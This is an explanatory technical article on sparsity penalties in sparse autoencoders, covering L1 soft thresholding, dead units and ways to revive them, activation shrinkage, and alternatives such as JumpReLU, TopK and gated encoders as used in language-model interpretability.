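# Sparsity penalties in autoencoders: what they do and do not fix about learned representations

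## Background: autoencoders, sparse codes and equivalent solutions

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns the input into the activations of a layer of hidden units, and a decoder rebuilds the input from those activations alone. The list of activations for one input is its code. Researchers want the code rather than the rebuilt copy, because they hope it will show the structure of the data more plainly than the raw input does. In *Autoencoders*, a chapter of their deep-learning textbook, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville trace the idea to the late 1980s and say it was traditionally used to reduce data to fewer numbers and to learn features.

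A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained with a penalty on hidden unit activity, so that most units stay at zero on any one input. The penalty clearly affects how many units are active, but its effect on which code the network learns, and on whether the units correspond to anything in the data, is less clear.

### The equations, and why many solutions fit

For an input x made of d numbers and a hidden layer of n units, the standard design is

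z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder uses weights W and biases b to compute one number per unit from the input x. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The resulting numbers are the units' activations, and together they form the code z. The decoder matrix D has one column per unit, called an atom, which is a direction in the input space. The atoms together are the dictionary. To produce the reconstruction x̂, the decoder multiplies each atom by its unit's activation, sums the results and adds an offset c that is the same for every input. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to lower the average over the data of the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂ over their d coordinates.

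If the code size n is smaller than the input dimension d, the network cannot copy every input exactly. With a linear decoder and squared error, it learns the same subspace as principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which they vary most. Goodfellow and his co-authors point out that once n reaches d, even a linear encoder and decoder can copy every input without learning anything useful about the data.

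An autoencoder with two-dimensional inputs (d = 2) and four units can reconstruct every input exactly in infinitely many ways. Suppose its encoder weights point in four directions a quarter-turn apart, its biases and offset are zero, and each atom equals its unit's encoder direction. Any input then activates at most two neighbouring units, and their atoms, weighted by the activations, sum to the input. If the four directions lie along the axes, the input (3, 0) has the code (3, 0, 0, 0). If all four are rotated by 45 degrees, the same input has the code (2.12, 0, 0, 2.12), and the decoder still recovers (3, 0). The reconstruction error is zero for every input at every rotation angle, so it cannot be used to choose between angles.

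Even when the dictionary is fixed, an input can have more than one sparse code. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The input (2, 1) is two of the first plus one of the second, but also one and a half of the third plus half of the fourth. Both codes are exact and use two atoms. Olshausen and Field, who proposed sparse codes as an account of cells in the visual cortex, call such codes "overcomplete" in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), meaning that they have more elements than the input space has effective dimensions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) notes that without conditions on the dictionary, several sparse codes can represent one observation equally well, and that having to learn the dictionary complicates the situation further. An SAE's encoder outputs a single code for each input, but which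 one depends on the weights that training happened to reach.

### Measuring sparsity

There are two common measures of how much of the hidden layer a code uses. L0 is the number of units that are not zero. L1 is the sum of the absolute activations. L0 is closer to what people mean by sparsity, but it is hard to optimise: it jumps by a whole unit whenever an activation leaves zero, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, and finding the best code with at most k active units is, as Nelson and colleagues say, NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. L1 does have a slope. The usual substitute is therefore to train on

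‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where λ sets the price of activation. For a ReLU unit this L1 penalty works much like a threshold, and activations too small to clear it become exactly zero.

It matters whether a unit outputs exactly zero or only a value close to it. A sigmoid unit, whose output varies smoothly between 0 and 1, never outputs exactly zero, though a penalty can push it very close. Rippel (2013), in *On representation and sparsity*, argued that this is not enough. Tiny activations can still differ from one input to the next, and a sufficiently flexible decoder can tell them apart, so a code full of them may carry as much information as before, only at a smaller scale. Rectified units can output exactly zero over a whole range of inputs.

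"Sparse" also has two senses. A table of activations for four inputs and four units shows the difference. The last two columns give each input's L0 and L1.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Input B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Input C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Input D | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Input D has the lowest L0 in the table and the highest L1, so the two measures need not rank codes the same way. The rows are fairly sparse, since no input uses more than two of the four units. The columns vary more, with units 2, 3 and 4 each responding to a single input and unit 1 responding to every input. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) gives the usual names for these two kinds of sparsity. Population sparsity means that only a few features describe each sample (the rows), and lifetime sparsity,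 or selectivity, means that each feature describes only a few samples (the columns). Neuroscientists use the same terms. *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system* measures both with one index, applied first to a single cell's responses across odours and then to all the cells' responses to a single odour.

If the rows and columns of the table are swapped, each unit is active on at most two inputs, but one input uses all four units. The average number of nonzero entries per row, which is what papers on SAEs normally mean by L0, still equals the average per column, because the table is square and both averages count the same seven entries. An L1 penalty summed over the data is also unchanged by the swap, since the activations still add up to 15. Sparse filtering, a method that optimises the sparsity of the code directly, also requires high dispersal, meaning that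 all features have about the same total activation. In the original table, unit 1 would fail this test because its activations total 12, while those of each other unit total 1.

### Why interpretability researchers use them

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, apply SAEs to language models. The input x is then a vector of the model's own activations, often a few thousand numbers that one layer computes while the model processes a text. Single neurons in such a layer often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation. The linear representation hypothesis proposes better ones. It holds that the activation vector, call it h, is a weighted sum of feature directions:

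h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

Here aᵢ is a fixed direction for feature i, and zᵢ is the strength of that feature in a given text. The number of features M is far larger than the number of dimensions, but only a few features are active at a time. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates this with a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal in a Wimbledon final. The headline involves tennis, two named players, a championship match, an event in England and a one-sided win, but almost none of the other concepts a text could express. A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap is tolerable because features that would interfere with one another are seldom active together.

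The sum has the same form as an SAE's decoder. If the hypothesis is right, it makes sense to look for a wide dictionary with a sparse code in the activations, and its atoms are candidates for the directions aᵢ. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application, followed this reasoning. Its hidden layer was a chosen multiple of the size of the activation vector, and an L1 term pushed each reconstruction towards a sparse combination of atoms. The aim was to learn a dictionary with an atom close to every feature of the network. Papers in this line often call the units latents or features, though calling them features rather presumes that they match the network's own features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that researchers choose a dictionary's width, so it is not a count of features.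 One dictionary they cite, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, has 34 million units, of which roughly 12 million are ever active.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the claim expressed by the sum above. Linear accessibility is the claim that a linear probe, a fixed weighted sum of the neurons, can read each zᵢ back out of h. An SAE's decoder relies on linear representation, and its encoder relies on something close to linear accessibility. Accessibility is the more demanding claim. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of neurons it requires grows with the square of the number of features active at once, whereas proportional growth is enough if any decoding method is allowed.

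It is unclear how far real language models satisfy either claim. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers using the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that a substantial fraction use the hypothesis to justify linear tools such as SAEs. The survey adopts an existing distinction between a strong version, on which all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak version, on which some are. Concepts that models arrange in a circle are among the counterexamples to the strong version. The weak version is very hard to refute, because however many features turn out not to be directions, others still could be. It is best to treat the hypothesis as a working assumption that makes it reasonable to search for a sparse dictionary but does not guarantee what the search will find.

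### Symmetry, gauge and identifiability

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some quantity unchanged. In a network, exchanging two units, along with their encoder weights, biases and atoms, leaves every reconstruction the same. Data can also have symmetries, as when points spread evenly around a circle have the same distribution after the circle turns. Formally, any set of inputs must be exactly as probable after the transformation as before (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026, *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*).

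A gauge is a free setting that changes the code but not how well it works, such as the angle of the four units in the plane. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, who use the same four-unit arrangement for inputs on a circle, took the term from physics. Their gauge is observable, however, because anyone who records the activations can work out the angle. The angle has no effect on function as long as the task respects the symmetry. If a task gives upright and sideways orientations a special meaning, the angle affects how well the code works, so the task fixes the gauge.

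A quantity is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it, apart from trivial changes such as the order of the units. For example, if two numbers add up to ten and differ by two, they must be six and four, although their order is not determined. The sum alone would not be enough to identify them. For SAEs, Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between independent training runs. Given unlimited data, two runs should produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the units. They require both to match because runs with the same dictionary can still produce different codes, as the two ways of writing (2, 1) illustrate.

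### What a penalty might fix

A sparsity penalty might determine how many units are active on each input. It might also determine which of several equivalent codes the network learns. And it might lead the units to match real features, meaning the factors that generated the data or, in a language model, the features the model represents.

The input (2, 1) has two exact codes with two active units each, so a low count of active units does not by itself select one code. A code that every training run finds can also contain the wrong features. Peng and colleagues imagine someone with a very small vocabulary who looks out of the window every day at a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the single word "sidewalktree". A sparsity penalty favors one unit for the pair over two, and if tree and sidewalk never appear apart in the data, every training run could settle on that single unit, even though they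 are separate things. A correct code may also use many units, because if many real features are present in an input at once, a code that represents all of them will not be very sparse.

Goodfellow and his co-authors show that an L1 penalty equals, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. An SAE can then be read as approximately fitting a model in which hidden causes, most of them weak or absent at any moment, produce the input. On that reading, its units are useful because they describe those causes, which would tie sparsity to real features. The argument is sound within the model, but training an SAE assumes the hidden causes and does not test whether the data arose that way.

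Each of these needs different evidence. L0 can be measured on a single trained network. Testing identifiability in Nelson and colleagues' sense takes at least two runs. They regard it as a prerequisite for recovering true features, since a method whose results vary from run to run cannot be reliably finding the same ones. Checking the units directly against real features requires knowing those features. Researchers know them if they built the data, but nobody knows them for a language model, so the checks there are indirect. For instance, researchers can test whether a description in words predicts when a unit is active, or whether changing the activation along the unit's atom changes the model's output. Shi and colleagues grade such evidence on six levels. Reading a feature's value back from the activations is near the bottom, recovering its direction is a step higher, and showing that the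 model uses the feature requires an intervention.

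## How an L1 penalty sets hidden units to zero

An L1 penalty can hold an activation at exactly zero because the penalty's slope stays the same as the activation shrinks. The effect is easiest to see in a single unit, because other units and a trained encoder complicate it.

### One unit

Let a be the activation that would reconstruct the input best, and z the activation actually used. With an L1 penalty the cost is

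(a − z)²/2 + λ|z|

For positive z, the slope of this cost is z − a + λ. It reaches zero at z = a − λ, which is positive only if a is larger than λ. For negative z, the slope reaches zero at z = a + λ, which is negative only if a is below −λ. If |a| is at most λ, any move away from zero raises the cost, so the best z is zero. This rule, called soft thresholding, sets z to zero when |a| ≤ λ and otherwise sets it to a moved towards zero by λ.

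With λ = 0.3, a = 1.0 gives z = 0.7, and a = 0.2 gives z = 0. When a = 0.2, keeping z at 0.2 would remove the error but add a penalty of 0.06, whereas setting z to 0 removes the penalty and leaves an error term of 0.02. The drop from 1.0 to 0.7 is shrinkage, a side effect of the penalty on units that stay active.

Unlike an L1 penalty, a squared penalty shrinks every activation by the same proportion, so none reaches zero unless it started there. Minimising (a − z)²/2 + λz²/2 gives z = a/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.3, 1.0 becomes 0.77 and 0.2 becomes 0.15.

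The difference comes from the slopes of the two penalties near zero. When z is zero, raising it slightly reduces the error term at a rate of a. The L1 penalty increases at a rate of λ, so if a is less than λ, raising z increases the total loss and z stays at zero. The squared penalty has slope λz, which is zero at z = 0, so any positive a moves z above zero.

A ReLU unit's output cannot be negative, so the soft-thresholding rule reduces to ReLU(a − λ). A unit whose weights compute a and whose bias is −λ implements this rule exactly. SAE training losses usually omit the factor of ½ on the squared error, which lowers the threshold to λ/2.

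### Many units sharing one reconstruction

With many units, the best activation for one depends on what the others already contribute. For a fixed dictionary D with atoms dᵢ of length one, the problem is to find the code z that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

Lőrincz, Palotai and Szirtes (2010), in *Sparse and silent coding in neural circuits*, describe this as the relaxed form of sparse coding. One way to solve it is iterative soft thresholding, the kind of method named in the title of *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*. Each iteration computes the residual r = x − Dz, the part of the input that the current code fails to reconstruct. It then adds η(dᵢ·r) to each activation, where η is a step size, and soft-thresholds the result by ηλ. A unit's activation grows when its atom points along the residual and shrinks when other units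 have already accounted for that part of the input.

Two overlapping atoms, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), show how units compete. With the input x = (1, 0) and λ = 0.3, the dot products of the atoms with the input are 1.0 and 0.8, both well above the threshold. If each unit applied the one-unit rule separately, the activations would be 0.7 and 0.5, and the reconstruction would overshoot to (1.1, 0.3). Iterative soft thresholding with η = 0.5 starts from zero and gives (0.35, 0.25) after one step and (0.43, 0.24) after two. The second activation then falls to zero by the eleventh step, and the first settles at 0.7. The residual is then (0.3, 0), and its dot product with d₂ is 0.24. Because this is below λ, the second unit stays at zero, although its atom resembles the input and the unit would have been active on its own.

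In the final code, the dot product dᵢ·r between a unit's atom and the residual equals λ for every unit with a positive activation, and its absolute value is at most λ for every unit at zero. An L1 penalty therefore sets a unit to zero when its atom could reconstruct too little of the input that the other units leave over.

Greedy methods make the competition more abrupt. As Lőrincz and colleagues describe it, matching pursuit repeatedly selects the atom with the largest projection on the residual and subtracts that atom's contribution. On the input above, it would select d₁ and stop, with an activation of 1.0 and no shrinkage. In its simple forms, though, a selected atom stays in the set, so an early mistake can affect many later choices.

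### What training does to a ReLU encoder

An SAE encodes an input by multiplying it by W, adding b and applying the ReLU once, without this iteration. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), Anthropic's early study of SAEs on a small language model, calls the encoder a linear, amortised approximation to stronger sparse coding algorithms. "Amortised" means that training does the optimisation in advance, by finding one set of weights to use on every input.

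Training builds some of the competition between units into the encoder weights. Bricken and colleagues found that units with similar atoms had encoder weights that pointed further apart than the atoms did, which kept one unit from responding to the other's inputs. They saw this in three units for different kinds of text in base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. In the two-atom case, a second unit with encoder weights (0, 5/3) and a bias of zero or less would be silent on (1, 0) at the first attempt, and would still respond to its own atom (0.8, 0.6).

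The penalty affects such an encoder only by changing its weights and biases. For one unit with encoder weights w, bias b and atom d, call p = w·x + b the pre-activation, so that z = ReLU(p). If the loss on one input is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ, its slope with respect to an active unit's pre-activation is

g = λ − 2(d·r)

For an active hidden unit, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is g = λ − 2(d·r), where d is the unit's atom and r is the residual. The λ comes from the penalty and pushes the activation down. The −2(d·r) comes from the reconstruction error and pushes the activation up if the atom points along the residual. Gradient descent with learning rate η changes the unit's bias by −ηg and its encoder weights by −ηg times the input x.

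Suppose the unit is active at p = 0.5, with λ = 0.3, d·r = 0.1, η = 0.01 and ‖x‖² = 4. Then g is 0.1. The bias falls by 0.001, and the weights change by −0.001 times x. On this input, these changes lower p by 0.005, to 0.495. The atom also moves slightly towards the residual. All inputs share the weights and bias, so the step also lowers the pre-activation by 0.003 on a second input whose dot product with x is 2. If the unit's pre-activation there was 0.002, it is now −0.001 and the activation is zero.

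Now suppose the unit is inactive on x, with p = −0.2. The ReLU is flat below zero, so a small change in p leaves z at zero and changes neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty. The gradients for w and b are therefore zero. The atom's gradient is also zero, because it is proportional to z. This holds even if the atom points along the residual and activating the unit would greatly reduce the error.

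These two cases explain how an L1 penalty creates zeros in a trained encoder. Gradients from the inputs that activate a unit gradually lower its pre-activations, and the unit outputs zero on any input where its pre-activation falls below zero. When training converges, the bias gradient averages to zero, so the average of 2(d·r) over the unit's active inputs must equal λ. The exact solution for a fixed dictionary meets that condition on every input where the unit is active. An encoder meets it only on average, so a unit may be active on an input where the exact solution would set it to zero, or the reverse.

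*Sparse Koopman Autoencoders Identify Local Dynamical Regimes in Multibasin Systems* (2026) compares encoders in networks that forecast dynamical systems, changing one component at a time. Without a penalty, ReLU hidden layers set about half of their activations to exactly zero. Adding an L1 penalty to the code made it sparser in all 225 paired runs, but significantly reduced forecasting error in only one system.

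In SAEs for language models, λ controls sparsity over a wide range. The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives results for SAEs with 131,072 units trained on the activations of a one-layer model. Their penalty multiplies each activation by its atom's length, so the network cannot lower the penalty just by shrinking activations and lengthening atoms. Raising λ from 2 to 5 to 10 cut the average L0 from 99.6 to 38.7 to 20.1 and increased the normalised reconstruction error from 0.031 to 0.066 to 0.131.

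### Dead units

At an L0 of 20, more than 99.9% of those 131,072 units are zero on a typical input. This is intended in a sparse code and doesn't harm the units, because a unit that is zero on one input can be active on the next and receive a gradient there. A dead unit, however, is zero on every input. Its gradient is therefore zero on every input, and so is the average over the dataset, which leaves its own weights, bias and atom with no gradient that could make it active again.

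Researchers can't check every possible input, so they call a unit dead if it stays inactive over a chosen amount of data. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a cutoff of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Bricken and colleagues used 12,500 training steps, or about 100 million activation vectors. The choice matters because many units are almost dead. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of units that were active on about one token in ten million, and almost none of them were interpretable. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda found no dead units, but more than half of all units were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. An autoencoder can therefore have few dead units but many useless ones.

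Such units may arise when an atom never points along the residual. Then d·r is about zero and the gradient of an active unit, g, is about λ, so training pushes the unit down nearly every time it activates. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability reports, gives much the same hypothesis, that these units never learned a useful decoder direction and received negative gradients whenever they became active.

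A strong penalty can also kill units that were active at the start of training. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained ReLU SAEs on a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, set up to start with no dead units. At the largest of four L1 coefficients, about 80% of the units died during training.

Other units are dead before the penalty has had any effect. If the inputs have mean μ and the biases start at zero, a unit's pre-activation is w·μ, which is the same for every input, plus w·(x − μ), which varies. When the mean is large compared with the variation, a unit whose weights point away from it starts far below zero, and no input can lift it. Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance by γ, the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random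 starting weights and roughly bell-shaped variation, they derive the fraction of units that the ReLU keeps at zero as

Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 when the test uses 100,000 inputs. At γ = 1 the formula gives almost no dead units. At γ = 4.26 it gives 16%, and as γ grows it approaches one half, since half of all random directions point away from the mean. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ ranked the measured rates well, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The penalty is therefore not to blame for every dead unit in an L1-trained SAE. Bricken and colleagues add several other causes, including a learning rate that is too high and batches that are too small.

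A dead ReLU unit has one natural way to revive. Many SAEs subtract the decoder's offset c from the input before encoding it. Active units keep supplying gradients to c, and as c changes, every unit's pre-activation shifts, which can make a dead unit active again. Simon and colleagues found that units with permanently negative pre-activations never revived when they froze this shared bias, and revived slowly when they trained it. At γ = 20, the bias had moved only about 90% of the way to the mean after two million steps.

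### Reviving dead units

Resampling gives dead units new weights. Bricken and colleagues pause training at four set points to find units that have not been active recently. For each one, they draw an input at random with probability proportional to the square of its loss, which favours inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. They scale this input to length one and use it as the unit's new atom. The encoder weights take the same direction but only a fifth of the average length among live units, and the bias is reset to zero. The unit then fires weakly on inputs like the one it was copied from, so ordinary gradient updates can train it. The method increased the number of units that were probably interpretable, but it also caused sudden spikes in the loss.

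Auxiliary losses provide a gradient where the ReLU has none. "Ghost grads", introduced in the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, uses the dead units alone to reconstruct the residual, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU. An exponential has a positive slope everywhere, so even a unit with a negative pre-activation gets a gradient. Anthropic reported very few dead units, and often none, with roughly double the computation. But the slope of an exponential is tiny far below zero, and Simon and colleagues suspect this is why ghost grads failed to revive units that a large mean had made inactive.

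AuxK, from Gao and colleagues, also trains dead units to reconstruct the residual, but uses only the 512 or so with the largest pre-activations and adds about 10% to the computation. They developed it for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of activations and need no L1 penalty. Without remedies, up to 90% of units died. With AuxK and encoder weights initialized parallel to the atoms, 7% were dead in an autoencoder with 16 million units trained on GPT-4 activations. AuxK still applies a ReLU to the dead units, as Simon and colleagues point out, so it sends no gradient to any with a negative pre-activation. It helps units whose pre-activations are positive but never rank in the top k, and can keep some of those pre-activations from falling below zero.

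A simpler loss acts on the pre-activation directly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a small charge on units that do not fire, for SAEs in which each unit has a learned threshold. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) writes the charge for one dead unit as

ReLU(τ − p)‖d‖

where τ is the threshold. Its slope with respect to p is −‖d‖ at any distance below the threshold, so the signal does not fade for deeply buried units. It also takes no account of the residual, which means that it can lift a unit back into use without giving it anything useful to represent.

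Preventing units from dying can work as well as reviving them. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that fewer than 1% of units were dead at the end of training, without resampling or ghost grads. It initialised the encoder weights as a copy of the atoms and raised λ from zero over the first 5% of training. Anthropic had not tested every change separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. For units silenced by a large mean, Simon and colleagues recommend setting the shared bias to the centre of the data before training. This removed nearly all such deaths, but the Stable Diffusion SAE that lost 80% of its units to a strong penalty had also been centred this way.

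### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, change the encoder without adding a loss. They start from the dot product w·d between a unit's encoder weights and its atom, which they call the alignment score. In the SAEs they examined, the scores formed two groups, with many units near 1 and a substantial number near 0. Units with higher scores tended to be easier to describe in words, though the correlation was modest (0.32).

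A case with one unit, one input and no biases or penalty shows why 1 is a natural value. Perfect reconstruction requires x = (w·x)d, so x must be some multiple s of d. Substituting sd for x on both sides gives w·d = 1. Aligned training imposes this value on every unit. It trains a free vector v in place of w, and computes the encoder weights as

w = v + d(1 − v·d)/‖d‖²

If d is (0.8, 0.6) and v is (0, 1), then v·d is 0.6 and w becomes (0.32, 1.24), whose dot product with d is 1. The constraint fixes only the part of w that lies along the atom, so it still allows encoder weights such as (0, 5/3), which kept the second unit at zero on the input (1, 0). Tied weights, an older and stricter design, force w to equal d. In Brzozowski and Chung's tests, they reduced dead units but made reconstruction worse.

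The experiments used activations from the language models Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 units had about 20% dead units, and aligned training reduced this to near zero in both models. It also improved reconstruction at matched sparsity. The reduction in dead units held for TopK autoencoders and for a training run ten times longer.

Brzozowski and Chung call this a structural solution because, in their account, the constraint keeps units from entering the zero-activation regime. The equations support a weaker claim. With w·d fixed at 1, moving the input along the atom raises the pre-activation in proportion to the distance moved, and the encoder weights cannot shrink to zero while the atom keeps its length. But the bias remains free, and a sufficiently negative one would still make the unit zero on every input in the data, with no gradient to recover it. The near-zero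 count of dead units is therefore an experimental result on two fairly small models. Anthropic's 2024 recipe also left fewer than 1% of units dead without the constraint, though on different models and with much longer training.

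## Shrunken activations and the alternatives to L1

Soft thresholding shrinks the activations it doesn't set to zero, so the code underestimates how much of each atom the input contains. This shrinkage doesn't make the code sparser, because a unit counts as active whether its value is 0.7 or 1.0.

Shrinkage depends on which units are active together. For two active atoms of length one with dot product c, the exact solution puts each activation λ/(1 + c) below the value that would reconstruct best. With λ = 0.3, the activations shrink by 0.3 each when the atoms are at right angles, 0.17 each when c = 0.8, and 0.6 each when c = −0.5. Adding the same constant back to every active unit would therefore not correct the shrinkage.

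### Measuring shrinkage

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by first recording which units the encoder activated on each input. They then held the decoder fixed and solved for the non-negative activations of those units that minimized reconstruction error. In ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, the new activations were larger on average than the encoder's. In TopK autoencoders, the changes were smaller and had no consistent direction.

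Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, used a measure that needs no re-solving:

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂·x]

where E is the average over the data. Dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest squared error that any single rescaling can achieve, so γ is 1 when there is no bias and below 1 when there is shrinkage. For a single unit shrunk from 1.0 to 0.7, it is 0.49/0.7, or 0.7. Comparing the average lengths of x̂ and x would be misleading, because an imperfect reconstruction tends to be shorter than its input even without shrinkage. On activations from a one-layer language model, L1-trained autoencoders had γ below 1, and γ fell further as λ rose.

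Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the re-solving test on a small synthetic model that packs 32 features into 8 dimensions. The L1 and TopK autoencoders each had 128 units and an L0 of about 4. Re-solving raised the L1 autoencoder's activations by 22.5% on average and removed 91.2% of its squared error. In the TopK autoencoder, it removed 64.8% of the squared error but lowered the average activation by only 0.05%. So the TopK activations were also inaccurate, but not biased in one direction.

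Correcting the activations does not undo all the effects of the L1 penalty, which also changes the learned weights. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of an L1-trained autoencoder and learned a new scale and shift for each unit. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to their own method, described below. Gao and colleagues likewise found that re-solving for the activations closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. Re-solving does not change the atoms, which can also be less accurate under L1. In Bal's synthetic model, the L1 autoencoders had a closely matching atom for 77% of the 22 features that the model represented well, while the TopK autoencoders had one for all 22.

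### Penalising the count

Shrinkage disappears if the penalty depends only on whether a unit is active. Suppose one unit has activation z and error (a − z)²/2, where a is the best activation without a penalty. If any nonzero z adds a fixed penalty λ, the total is λ at z = a and a²/2 at z = 0. Any other value of z has the same penalty as z = a but more error. The best z is therefore a if |a| is greater than √(2λ), and zero otherwise.

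JumpReLU is the version of this rule for non-negative units. It outputs the pre-activation p if p > θ, and 0 otherwise. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each unit its own learned threshold θ and trained on

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the L0 of the code. They point out that a ReLU unit often has small positive pre-activations on inputs that lack its feature. Lowering the bias removes these false alarms but also lowers every correct activation by the same amount. A separate threshold removes them and leaves the rest alone.

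The threshold is awkward to train. A tiny change in θ almost never alters the loss on a given input, so ordinary backpropagation gives θ no gradient. The average loss over the data does change smoothly, because a slightly higher threshold silences the unit on the few inputs just above it. The slope of the average loss with respect to θ is

(average error added per silenced activation − λ) × (density of pre-activations at θ)

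*Jumping Ahead* estimates this slope with a straight-through estimator, using inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ. The other weights get gradients only from the reconstruction error, so the sparsity penalty doesn't shrink the activations of active units.

These autoencoders reconstructed activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B at least as well as TopK autoencoders did at the same L0, and human raters found the two kinds' units about equally interpretable. A few units, less than 0.06% of the 131,000, were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret.

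### Fixing the count

TopK drops the penalty, so training minimises only the reconstruction error. The encoder computes TopK(Wx + b), which keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Makhzani and Frey proposed the rule in 2013, and Gao and colleagues scaled it up to large language models.

The rules are easiest to compare on one input. Suppose four units have orthogonal atoms of length one, and their pre-activations, (1.0, 0.6, 0.35, 0.1), are also the activations that would reconstruct the input exactly. The L1 row uses the one-unit loss from the previous section, with the factor of ½ on the squared error.

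| Rule | Output | L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.3 | (0.7, 0.3, 0.05, 0) | 3 | 0.28 |
| TopK, k = 2 | (1.0, 0.6, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.13 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.3 | (1.0, 0.6, 0.35, 0) | 3 | 0.01 |

L1 and JumpReLU keep the same three units here, so the difference in their errors comes entirely from shrinkage. TopK discards the 0.35 and keeps only two units, but its error is still less than half that of L1.

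*AbsTopK* (2025) proves that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK are all proximal operators, meaning that each returns the code that minimises the squared distance from the pre-activations plus some penalty. The penalty is L1 for ReLU and L0 for the other two. An SAE's encoder then amounts to one step of an iterative method like the one in the previous section. One step gives the exact solution when the atoms are at right angles, as in the table, but generally not when they overlap.

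TopK's main limitation is that it uses the same number of units for a simple input as for a complicated one. A TopK autoencoder can also reconstruct poorly when k is much larger than it was in training. When Gao and colleagues raised k after training, reconstruction improved slightly at first and then became much worse. Training with a second reconstruction loss that used 4k units prevented this, but made reconstruction at k slightly worse.

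BatchTopK, introduced by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxes the limit by keeping the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs. Suppose a batch consists of the input above and a second one with pre-activations (0.3, 0.2, 0.05, 0). With k = 2, the four largest values are 1.0, 0.6, 0.35 and 0.3, so three units stay active for the first input and one for the second.

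Under this rule an input's code depends on the other inputs in the batch, which is undesirable once training is over. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest positive activation in each of many batches and use the average as a single threshold θ for all units, which makes the trained autoencoder a JumpReLU autoencoder. On the language model GPT-2 Small, the number of active units per input ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the inputs with very few active units came from the marker that opens each text, which carries little information.

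### Restricting or bending the L1 penalty

A gated encoder keeps the L1 penalty but applies it only to the decision about which units are active. The design of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and their co-authors computes two numbers per unit, a gate value g and a magnitude m:

z = ReLU(m) if g > 0, and 0 otherwise

The penalty is λ Σ ReLU(gᵢ). In the four-unit example, it might lower the gate values to (0.7, 0.3, 0.05, −0.2) while the magnitudes stay at (1.0, 0.6, 0.35, 0.1). The output is then (1.0, 0.6, 0.35, 0), the same as for JumpReLU. The on/off step blocks gradients from the main reconstruction to the gate, so an extra loss trains the positive gate values to reconstruct the input too, through a frozen copy of the decoder. The extra loss adds about 50% to the computation of each training step.

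To save parameters, the gate and the magnitude share an encoder direction for each unit, with separate biases and a scale factor. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the gate penalty sends no gradient to the magnitude's own bias and scale. The gradient does reach the shared direction, so L1 still has some influence on what the encoder detects. In the original tests, gated autoencoders had γ close to 1 and often needed only half as many active units as L1 autoencoders for comparable reconstruction. The L1 autoencoders had 50% more units in total, to make up for the gated autoencoders' extra computation.

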